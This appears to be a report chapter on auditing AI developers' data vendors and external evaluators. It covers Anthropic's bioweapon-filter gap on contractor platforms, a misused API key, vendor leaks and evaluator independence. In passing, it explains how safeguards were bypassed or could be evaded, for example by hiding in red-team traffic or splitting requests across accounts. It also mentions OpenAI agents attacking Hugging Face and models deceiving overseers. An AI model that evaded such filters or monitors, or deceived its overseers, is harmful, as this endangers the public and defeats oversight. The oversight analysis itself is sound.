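Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, gives the clearest example of a developer losing control of its data workers' access. Anthropic uses classifiers, AI filters that read conversations and can block them, to prevent its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. It first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not work on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers.

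About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations. Anthropic had left the vetting to its vendors, and it now concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even low-level attackers. It adds in a footnote that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026, for instance as a red-teamer.

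The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It stopped the filters from blocking anything and from recording what they would have blocked. Anthropic still had the transcripts, but no alert reached anyone whose job was to investigate it. If the logging had continued, a reviewer could have noticed the dangerous requests within days of the first one.

The lack of alerts could also have misled an auditor, because a working system would produce none if nobody asked for anything dangerous. But some of the contractors were red-teamers, whose job was to make dangerous requests, so the absence of any alerts from them was a sign that the alerting system was broken.

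An auditor could have tested this in a few minutes by logging in as an ordinary contractor and sending a harmless phrase that the filter was set to block. The test passes only if the filter blocks the phrase and the alert reaches a reviewer. The auditor should repeat it for each type of account, since an exemption may apply to only one. Blocking and logging should also have separate switches, so that staff with a good reason to turn off blocking don't turn off logging too.

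Developers put much of their effort into finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its filters. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) suggests that someone who claims to have beaten the filters may well have gone around them instead. A developer therefore has to check both which traffic goes through its filters and how well the filters work on that traffic.

Anthropic published an earlier risk report in February 2026, while the gap was still open. It now admits it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It has since corrected that report's rating of the chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low".

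### What the later review could miss

To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had typed during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 440 from elsewhere. All but 62 of the 440 came from deliberate red-teaming, as Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* also reports.

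Staff read all 62, along with 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review is fairly good evidence about ordinary contractors with no reason to discuss pathogens. It is weaker evidence about red-teamers, whose job Anthropic thinks an attacker could have obtained. An attacker's questions would have looked like part of the work, so they would probably have been among the 378 transcripts that Anthropic attributed to red-teaming. If staff drew their sample of 30 from those 378, and 34 of the 378 were genuine misuse, the sample had about a 5% chance of missing all 34. If only one was misuse, the chance of missing it was 92%. Reading all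 378 would have taken little work compared with the rest of the review.

Even a full reading might not have been enough, because a dangerous question looks the same whoever types it. Staff would also have had to compare each transcript with the person's assignment and find out who was using the account. The same applies to the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams.

Sonnet 5 could also have missed requests that someone split across several conversations or accounts. It examined what people typed, so it might also have missed innocent-looking questions that drew dangerous answers. Anthropic could estimate the miss rate by planting known examples of each kind among the old transcripts and running the search again.

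The short conversations are only partly reassuring. Discussing the biology section as a whole, thezvi argues that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few problems, and that a single exchange could be enough to solve one. That seems right for someone already skilled, but a novice would probably need sustained help.

Outsiders have checked little of this. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the part of the report on misalignment, which is a different subject. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight of the company, can demand an external review of a risk report but did not ask for one. Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

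### An API key in the wrong hands

Anthropic's report also covers a separate failure on the same platforms. In April 2026, an outside tip led the company to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had obtained an API key, a code that lets software query models directly. They had used it to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to a small group of partners.

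The route was open for several weeks. For about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, also without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. According to The Next Web, nobody copied the model itself, reached customer data or broke into Anthropic's main networks.

This time there were logs of the misuse, and Anthropic reviewed them. thezvi accepts that a biological weapon was an unlikely purpose and worries more about distillation, in which someone trains another model on the answers. To detect distillation, an auditor would look for large numbers of varied questions sent faster than a person could type, since a search for questions about pathogens would miss it.

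The quick response came only after somebody outside the company had noticed. A key issued for one project should work only with that project's models, and any attempt to use it with another model should alert the developer. An auditor can test both by making such an attempt.

Around the same time, Anthropic told reporters it was investigating claims that a group of outsiders had accessed Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). Bloomberg had reported that the group met in a private online forum. The date and the model match, but it has not been established that this was the same event.

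### Leaks at Mercor and Scale AI

The forum group was reportedly helped by information leaked in a separate breach at Mercor, a firm that recruits specialists to train AI models. That detail comes from *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview*, a summary of Bloomberg's article by the security company PointGuard AI, so it needs some caution. If it is correct, one vendor's breach helped outsiders get in through another vendor. A developer that hears of a breach at any supplier should therefore ask what the stolen material reveals about its other systems.

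Wired reported in April 2026 that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects with the firm.

In June 2025, Business Insider was able to read thousands of pages about Scale AI's projects for Meta, Google and xAI because Scale had put them in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some documents were labeled "confidential", and others contained contractors' private email addresses. Scale said it was investigating and disabled public sharing from its systems.

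It is hard to tell how much the leak hurt Scale, because Meta had just bought 49% of the company and Reuters had already reported that Google planned to leave over that deal. An auditor can check for the same mistake by opening a sample of project links in a browser that isn't logged in to any account.

### Matching the vetting to the access

Thorough background checks on 50,000 people would be slow and expensive, and most of them don't need powerful access. Reducing their access first makes more sense. For example, a worker who only has to choose between two finished answers doesn't need a box for typing questions.

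| Access | Checks before the first task |
|---|---|
| Rates finished answers | Proof of identity and one account per person |
| Converses freely with the filters on | The same, plus a check of work history and limits on models and volume |
| Converses with some filters off | All of these, plus an interview, references and approval of the named person by the developer |

Suppose 60 of the feedback vendor's 4,000 workers need to use the model with its biological filters off, and a thorough background check costs $200 per person. Checking those 60 costs $12,000, while checking everyone costs $800,000. It is also more practical to read a good share of the conversations when the group is small. That matters because a background check can show that a person has no record of wrongdoing, but not what they intend to do with the model.

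As with evaluation runs, the auditor should start from an independent list, here the platform's active accounts. For each account, the vendor should be able to show a check dated before the first login. If a subcontractor did the check, the auditor needs to see the subcontractor's evidence too.

Vetting is of little use if the person who passed it lends the account to someone else. A login code sent to the worker's phone makes lending harder, but the worker can pass the code on. Some vendors could ask for a live photograph at random times. This works better, but it leaves the vendor holding thousands of people's facial images, which might attract thieves. Checking the logs for suspicious patterns is less intrusive. An account in use 20 hours a day probably has more than one user, although two accounts used from the same house may belong to a couple who do the same job.

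### Known answers and repeated labels

Even good vetting doesn't measure the quality of the work. The usual first check on quality is to hide items with known answers among a worker's ordinary tasks. Experts agree on the answers beforehand, and the worker can't tell which items are tests.

Suppose each worker gets 20 hidden items and must answer at least 17 correctly. A weak worker who is right 70% of the time would have about an 11% chance of passing, while a good worker who is right 90% of the time would have about a 13% chance of failing. If 3,800 of the 4,000 workers were this good, the vendor would wrongly fail about 500 of them. Giving those who fail a second set of items would cut wrongful failures to under 2% of good workers, but about one in five weak workers would then pass.

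Workers may share the answers in online groups, so the vendor has to keep replacing the items. Items with known answers also tend to be clear-cut, so a high score on them may be weak evidence of how someone handles difficult judgements, which are often why the developer wanted a human.

The vendor can give difficult items to two people who can't see each other's answers. For example, two workers might each label 200 requests as harmless or harmful.

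| | Second worker: harmless | Second worker: harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First worker: harmless | 130 | 20 | 150 |
| First worker: harmful | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The two workers agree on 170 of the 200 requests, or 85%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because the first worker labels 75% of requests "harmless" and the second labels 70% "harmless". If they chose at random in those proportions, both would say "harmless" for 52.5% of requests (0.75 × 0.70) and "harmful" for 7.5% (0.25 × 0.30), so they would agree on 60%.

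Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the workers have filled:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With only 200 requests, the margin of error puts kappa between roughly 0.50 and 0.75.

Raw agreement can hide a serious problem when one label is rare. Suppose each worker calls 190 of the 200 requests harmless, and they agree on 95% of the total. That is higher than 85%, but chance agreement is now 90.5%, so kappa falls to about 0.47. Each worker called ten requests harmful, but they agreed on only five of them. If the developer bought the labels to teach a model what to refuse, agreement on the 185 requests both called harmless does little to make up for this. An auditor should ask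 for the full table, since neither the percentage nor kappa alone shows which label has low agreement.

### Why workers can agree and all be wrong

Kappa measures how much workers agree, but they can agree on a wrong answer. If the instructions tell workers to prefer the more confident answer, they may all choose a confident falsehood over a hesitant truth. If none of them knows chemistry, they may all mark a dangerous request as safe because it uses an unfamiliar name for a toxin. A bonus for matching the majority makes this worse, because a worker who spots the error loses money by reporting it.

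Vendors often send only the disagreements to an expert. In the first example, the expert would see 30 requests but not the 130 that both workers called harmless. Suppose the expert reads 40 of those 130 at random and finds that six are harmful. Then about 20 of the 130 are probably mislabelled, and repeated labelling would have caught none of them. The expert should have had no part in writing the instructions.

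Workers can also agree because they have asked the same chatbot. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of online workers used AI to write summaries when nobody had told them not to. Asking them not to and blocking copy and paste cut that figure by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another, which is a drawback for a developer paying for a range of human judgement. Chatbots have improved a lot since then, so the share of workers using them may well be higher now.

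Software for detecting AI writing is a poor basis for punishing anyone. If it wrongly flags 5% of honest workers, a vendor with 3,000 of them would wrongly accuse 150. Better clues include long answers that appear all at once and near-identical wording from people who have never met. The auditor can also have someone ask the worker about a recent answer, since a person who wrote it can usually explain the reasoning. Letting workers declare AI use without penalty on tasks where it does no harm also helps, because the developer can then label that data correctly.

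### Tracing a bad batch

These checks will sometimes find a problem after delivery, so each label needs a provenance record. The record should contain a code for the worker, the subcontractor's name, the version of the instructions, the model that produced the answers, any declared AI use, and any later change by a reviewer. The vendor can keep the list that matches codes to names, which protects workers' privacy but still allows an investigation.

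Suppose the vendor learns that one subcontractor's staff had been pasting tasks into a chatbot since June. These records let the developer pull out that firm's 12,000 labels and have an expert recheck 300 of them. Otherwise, it has to doubt the whole delivery. The records have to be kept for at least as long as the developer uses the data, which may be longer than an evaluator's run records need to be kept.

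The auditor can test provenance by choosing a few items from the developer's training data and asking the vendor to trace each one to a person and a set of instructions.

### Pay, conditions and what developers disclose

Paying more doesn't reliably improve the work. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts found that online workers did more tasks when the pay rose, but did them no better. The way people were paid did matter, as a quota, which pays only for finishing a whole set, produced better work for less money than paying for each piece. The tasks were simple, such as putting traffic photographs in order, so the result may not apply to a medical question that takes an hour to answer.

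Low pay may matter more for security. Someone who earns $2 an hour has more to gain from renting out an account than someone who earns $40. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy customer data. The case shows that criminals look for insiders among outsourced workers, but it doesn't prove that better wages would have prevented the bribery.

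Working conditions also affect whether anyone reports a problem. Any contractor who noticed that a model answered alarming questions could, in principle, have warned Anthropic during those eleven months. But a worker paid by the task earns nothing while writing a report, and may fear losing the account over the conversation that revealed the fault. A customer's response can also hurt workers who did nothing wrong. According to Wired, Mercor's contractors on Meta projects could not log hours during Meta's pause. Developers can reduce these fears by paying for time spent on reports, accepting reports directly as well as through the vendor, and promising not to close an account because of an honest report.

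Little public information exists about AI developers' data vendors and their workers. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic no points for naming its largest sources of human-made data, publishing the instructions it gives them, or describing how workers are treated. To earn the last point, a developer must publish workers' pay, their protections, and any country where at least a quarter of them live. Anthropic says only that it uses its own teams and a variety of vendors, and that it works with platforms that share its belief in fair pay.

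Anthropic does disclose more about protections. Its services agreement requires vendors of crowd work to meet the minimum expectations in its wellbeing standards and to "consider" its best practices. An auditor can hold a vendor to the minimum, but a vendor could consider the best practices, reject them all and still comply. Stanford CRFM based this assessment on documents for the Claude 4 models of 2025, and Anthropic may have changed its terms since.

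A developer can calculate what workers earn from the platform's record of how long tasks take and the vendor's record of what it paid for each. If a comparison task pays 50 cents and the typical worker needs four minutes, including time spent on instructions, the worker earns $7.50 an hour. The auditor should also talk in private to a few workers chosen from the platform's list, because having a manager in the room will affect what they are willing to say.

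## Who should audit the evaluators

A developer has good reason to check both its data vendors and its outside evaluators, but it has a conflict of interest when it checks evaluators, because their job includes reporting bad news about its models. Suspending a careless data vendor means losing some labels, while suspending a careless evaluator may also suppress a report the developer didn't want anyone to read. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can tie up the evaluator's staff with inspections, withhold the next model or end the contract, and each of these can look like ordinary supplier control.

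### Separating safety checks from control over findings

Suppose an evaluator tells a developer on 3 June that its new model could help a novice make a pathogen. On 5 June the developer's auditors visit the evaluator, find three access keys that should have expired in May, and suspend its access. The keys are a real fault that it would be negligent to ignore, but the suspension also stops the evaluator from finishing its tests before the model's release. Someone who reads only the audit report can't tell whether the developer wanted to fix the fault or stop the tests.

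The developer's treatment of other suppliers is better evidence. If it found expired keys at a data vendor in April and gave the vendor a week to cancel them, the evaluator should have had a week too. Writing a scale of sanctions before any audit makes the comparison easier. An expired key might require cancellation and an explanation, while an open network might require a halt to all tests on it. The people who apply the scale shouldn't report to the team that wants the model released.

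The developer needs authority over anything that could let a model or its secrets escape, such as who holds accounts, whether the network is sealed and where the evaluator stores transcripts. The evaluator needs authority over what it tests, how it scores the results, what it concludes and whether it publishes. Some decisions fall under both. For example, an evaluator may want internet access to make a hacking test realistic, while the developer considers it unsafe. The developer should be able to refuse, because other people's computers are at risk, but the evaluator should be free to report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

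An evaluator that controls its methods is less independent if others control the resources it needs to use them. Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over an evaluation's design from authority over the computers, funding and model access it needs. In the projects they studied, evaluators with authority only over design had partial independence at most. They treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but free credits from a provider as only partly under its control. An evaluator that refuses a developer's money but accepts free use of its models therefore still depends partly on that developer.

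### The argument over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the private negotiations who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

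Anthropic disputed part of this account. It told Reuters that returning evaluators control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it keeps the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it doesn't seek the right to approve full reports. It redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose that it made major redactions.

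A new evaluator is probably more likely to misunderstand a model, but it is also the least able to resist pressure. The developer could be allowed to comment on the evaluation to correct mistakes, but not to approve it. Brundage and colleagues recommend roughly this. The company would have a formal opportunity to correct factual errors but would be barred from unduly influencing the conclusions.

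The companies also fear that evaluators working inside their offices will take secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that the parties have discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer would probably make staff less candid. A ban on simultaneous work would be hard on small evaluators and make developers more difficult to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows another way to protect secrets when one evaluator assesses several companies. METR wrote a private report for each participant, the participants approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

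This doesn't help much when the secret is the evidence of danger. If a developer's training method rewards a model for hiding its reasoning, the method may be both a trade secret and the most important thing in the report. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, a regulator. A regulator with the full version could at least tell whether the redactions had changed the report's meaning.

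Delay can also weaken a report. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. That makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit. If the finding is that a model deceives its overseers, the delay may mainly help the developer release the model before the finding is public, so the contract should limit its length.

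Evaluators may also hold back without being asked. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But Reuters reports that they admitted that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

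In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan also describes evaluators who feel they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Giving evaluators a right to publish can't ease this fear much if the developer still decides whom to invite next time.

In September more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also want each developer to give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff. A developer that works with several groups gains less by excluding the most critical one.

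### What embedded evaluators may see and say

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access meant to resemble an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed to this arrangement on 12 September, after Anthropic had done so. On 16 November, OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo, Transluce (a research lab that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (which analyses the internal workings of models).

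| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
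| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo has published some of its conditions, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), quotes them at length. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence that supports a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

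The confirmation rule guards against employees who are mistaken, and Apollo's right to disclose a refusal makes the rule harder to abuse. The limits on whom Apollo may talk to are harder to defend. OpenAI approves those employees in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report. An employee therefore can't report a problem to them discreetly. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the four can read the company's internal chat.

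OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks the four assessors are good choices but that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the programme more harshly, partly because each assessor has different terms. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the assessors and OpenAI have themselves published most of the terms the article objects to.

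Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. An evaluator has a reason to please a client that might buy it. A supplier auditor should ask about takeover talks as well as fees and shareholdings.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership.

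Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes in full, he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but that it didn't specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the industry is losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

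Balesni also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), another NPR report. She says she had previously needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

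OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and says it strongly agrees with the letter's recommendations. METR declined to comment.

The public evidence isn't enough to settle this. OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers mishandled, which it may have legal reasons to withhold, and the researchers can't disprove an accusation without details. One of their fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far, since OpenAI named METR as one of four assessors in November. The effect on other employees is harder to measure. An employee who has seen the main contact for an outside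 investigation lose his job may say as little as possible to the next investigator, whatever the real reason for the dismissal.

The letter asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. An auditor could ask any developer for such a policy. The policy should name the contacts for each evaluation, list what they may share without asking, and identify who can approve anything else the same day. A record of those approvals would help to prove real leaks and guard against false accusations.

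### Four ways to audit an evaluator

So far, this section has assumed that a single developer audits the evaluator. Several developers could instead audit it jointly, as American nuclear operators do with their suppliers through NUPIC. An independent body could also accredit evaluators, or a government could license and inspect them.

| | Independence | Expertise | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
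| Each developer audits | Weak, because the auditor works for the company under evaluation | Strong on that developer's own models and settings | High for the evaluator, which repeats the audit for every customer | Days |
| Joint audit | Better, because no single developer decides, though all may prefer lenient evaluators | Can afford specialists | Lowest per customer | Weeks, since everyone has to agree on the scope |
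| Accreditation | Good, if the body doesn't depend on fees from those it approves | Few qualified assessors exist | A fixed fee that small evaluators may struggle to pay | Months, and slow to change |
| State licence or inspection | Strong against developers, weaker against politicians | Hard to recruit at government pay, but can compel evidence | Public money or a levy | Years to set up, but can then stop work at once |

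These ratings are judgements, and they depend on how well each arrangement is run. Accreditation could reproduce the original conflict if evaluators choose and pay the body that accredits them. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit that has overseen the auditors of American listed companies since the Enron scandal. The new body could revoke an evaluator's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

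State inspection has a weakness too, because some evaluators are state bodies and the state would be inspecting itself. AISI's plan to have METR review its July incident is more convincing than a review by another part of the British government would have been.

A joint audit looks like the most practical improvement for now, because it needs no new law and only a few developers have to agree. But if it misses a fault, every developer relying on it can miss the fault too. Suppose five developers use one evaluator whose test environments share a hidden fault. An audit by one developer has a 60% chance of finding it, while an audit by a joint team with better specialists has an 85% chance. Each developer could also make a small check of its own exercises, with a 30% chance of finding the fault.

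| Arrangement | Average number of developers who wrongly approve | Chance that all five wrongly approve |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate audits, results kept private | 2 | 1% |
| One joint audit | 0.75 | 15% |
| One joint audit and five small checks, results shared | 0.13 | 2.5% |
| Five separate audits, results shared | 0.05 | 1% |

The joint audit produces fewer mistaken approvals than private audits do, but each mistaken approval affects all five developers. Adding the small checks removes most of this risk with modest extra work. Five full audits with shared results would work best if the evaluator had time for them. The figures depend on the checks missing faults independently, so they are too optimistic if all five developers use the same checklist.

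Approvals should expire, and whoever runs the joint audit should keep a list of the developers that rely on each one, so that they all learn of a withdrawal on the same day.

A joint audit protects an evaluator from one angry customer. If the five developers pay equal amounts, losing one costs the evaluator a fifth of its income, but losing the joint approval could cost it all of its income. A developer that has just received an unfavourable report therefore shouldn't vote on that evaluator's approval, and the evaluator needs somewhere to appeal. Competition authorities may also object if rival companies decide together whom not to hire. The group could partly avoid this by sharing the audit report and letting each developer decide for itself whether to hire the evaluator.

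### The Gujarat experiment

None of these arrangements has a track record in AI. The best evidence on what happens when a company stops choosing and paying its own auditor comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. These plants were in much the same position as an AI developer that hires an evaluator.

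The economists worked with the regulator for two years on 473 plants. They randomly picked 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, the economists assigned auditors at random instead of letting plants choose them, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers visited a random sample of the plants soon after the auditors did and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

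The economists also had engineers repeat some measurements under the old system. Auditors had reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the repeat measurements found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings wrongly showed a plant in compliance.

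The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly only at the plants under the new one, so the drop probably wasn't just because the new system attracted more honest people.

The plants responded by cutting emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest change. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters. The regulator mostly reserved its severe penalties for extreme violations, so these plants probably had the most to fear from an accurate report. Gujarat began randomly assigning auditors for its regular audits in 2015.

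The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. A reform that copied only the cheapest change might achieve much less.

### What could carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest feature to copy. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and the fund would pay evaluators at fixed rates. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money in this way, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Siegel-Singh compares the current arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Someone other than the developers would have to run the fund, or the developers would still choose which evaluators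 it paid.

Random assignment is harder, because only two or three firms may be able to do a particular job. Even so, drawing one of three names at random would stop the developer from choosing the most lenient firm. The developer could object to a firm for a stated reason, such as the firm's current work inside a rival, and the fund would decide whether the reason was good enough.

Repeat measurement would suit AI evaluations quite well, provided the developer keeps the exact version of the model. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tasks without seeing the first team's results. If an evaluator had falsified 10 results out of 100, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. The second team also needs its own access to the model, since the first team's files may be incomplete.

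AI evaluators probably shouldn't be paid for accuracy yet. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model intended to deceive anyone. If evaluators earned more for agreeing with a second team that repeated their work, they might avoid difficult questions or report whatever they expected the other team to report.

The regulator's role also matters. The plants had reason to clean up because honest reports went to an authority that could punish them. An honest report on an AI model may reach only the developer that commissioned it, unless the law or the contract requires sharing it with others.

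### Which rules apply to whom

Several American states passed laws on outside evaluation in 2026. Some of the laws refer to an independent verification organisation (IVO), an expert body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. The details of these laws given below come from Kalkar and colleagues.

| Rule | Date | Legal force | Whom it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026; would-be IVOs need a state designation by 2028 | Binding on organisations that seek the status, but no developer has to use one | Evaluators |
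| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; registration by 2029 | Binding | Evaluators that audit AI |
| Illinois SB 315 | Became law in July 2026; yearly audits from 2028 | Binding | Large developers directly, and their auditors through a requirement to be qualified |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025 | Voluntary to sign, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the binding AI Act | Developers directly, and evaluators through conditions on whom developers may use |
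| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Voluntary | The developers that signed |

California's SB 813 comes closest to an audit of the evaluator. To be designated, an applicant has to show the state's Government Operations Agency that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. Designation doesn't prove that the evaluator works safely.

The EU code requires signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, except models similar to ones they have already shown to be safe. The outsiders must have relevant expertise and suitable security, and agree to protect confidential information. A signatory is also excused if it searches properly and finds nobody qualified, but the signatory itself judges the candidates. A public list of accredited evaluators would make that excuse harder to use.

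Independent evaluation is one of the four measures in the White House accord, but Reuters notes that the one-page document doesn't explain how to conduct the reviews. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding". It has still had some effect, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord.

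A legal duty wouldn't remove every problem. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Bauer-Kahan worries more about voluntary tests that companies stage to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them. Both could be right, since a law can force a developer to let an evaluator in but can't easily make its staff cooperate.

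Two other schemes would give developers less choice over who assesses them. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 creating a pilot in which the state selects up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against its own risk standards. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would govern both developers and evaluators, and would require large developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce.

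California may also go further. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November 2026 on whether the most powerful developers should have to accept embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate AI audit. It is unclear whether the group has published its recommendations. Illinois's first compulsory audits are due in 2028, so developers there may have to choose auditors before anyone has agreed on what makes an auditor adequate.

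## Where audits fail when the work has no fixed physical system

Auditors of AI evaluators will use methods from industries that make or maintain machines. A sceptic could object that these methods depend on having a machine to inspect. A safety valve has an approved drawing, comes from the same factory every year, and does nothing to the test bench during a test. An AI evaluation may last two days on rented computers, and the model may attack a third party's website.

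The contrast with nuclear power and aviation is real but easy to exaggerate, because both industries also audit intangible work. The nuclear quality rules cover services, such as calibration, as well as physical parts such as valves, and calibration produces only a number on a certificate. Both industries also approve software. The FAA, for example, recognises a standard called DO-178C, under which the makers of flight software trace each requirement to the code that meets it and the tests that check it. The objection therefore has to rest on particular features of AI testing, some of which cause much more trouble than others.

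### No approved design

DO-178C works because someone has written down what the software should do. No comparable specification exists for a large AI model, which gets its abilities from training. A cyber evaluation exists partly to find out what those abilities are.

The best reply is that the auditor is examining the evaluator, not the model. The test environment can have an approved design, made up of signed settings, a list of permitted targets and a software version. An auditor can compare the actual network with that design, much as an inspector compares a valve with its drawing.

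The reply is weaker for the test itself. A laboratory can calibrate a pressure gauge against a reference instrument, but an evaluator measuring a new model's hacking ability has no known correct value to compare the result with. There is also no agreement on a hacking test's critical characteristics, the properties that must be right before anyone can rely on it. Lawfare cites the law professor Lesley McAllister's warning that outside inspectors become less reliable and consistent when they have no objective standards to apply.

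### Environments rebuilt for every run

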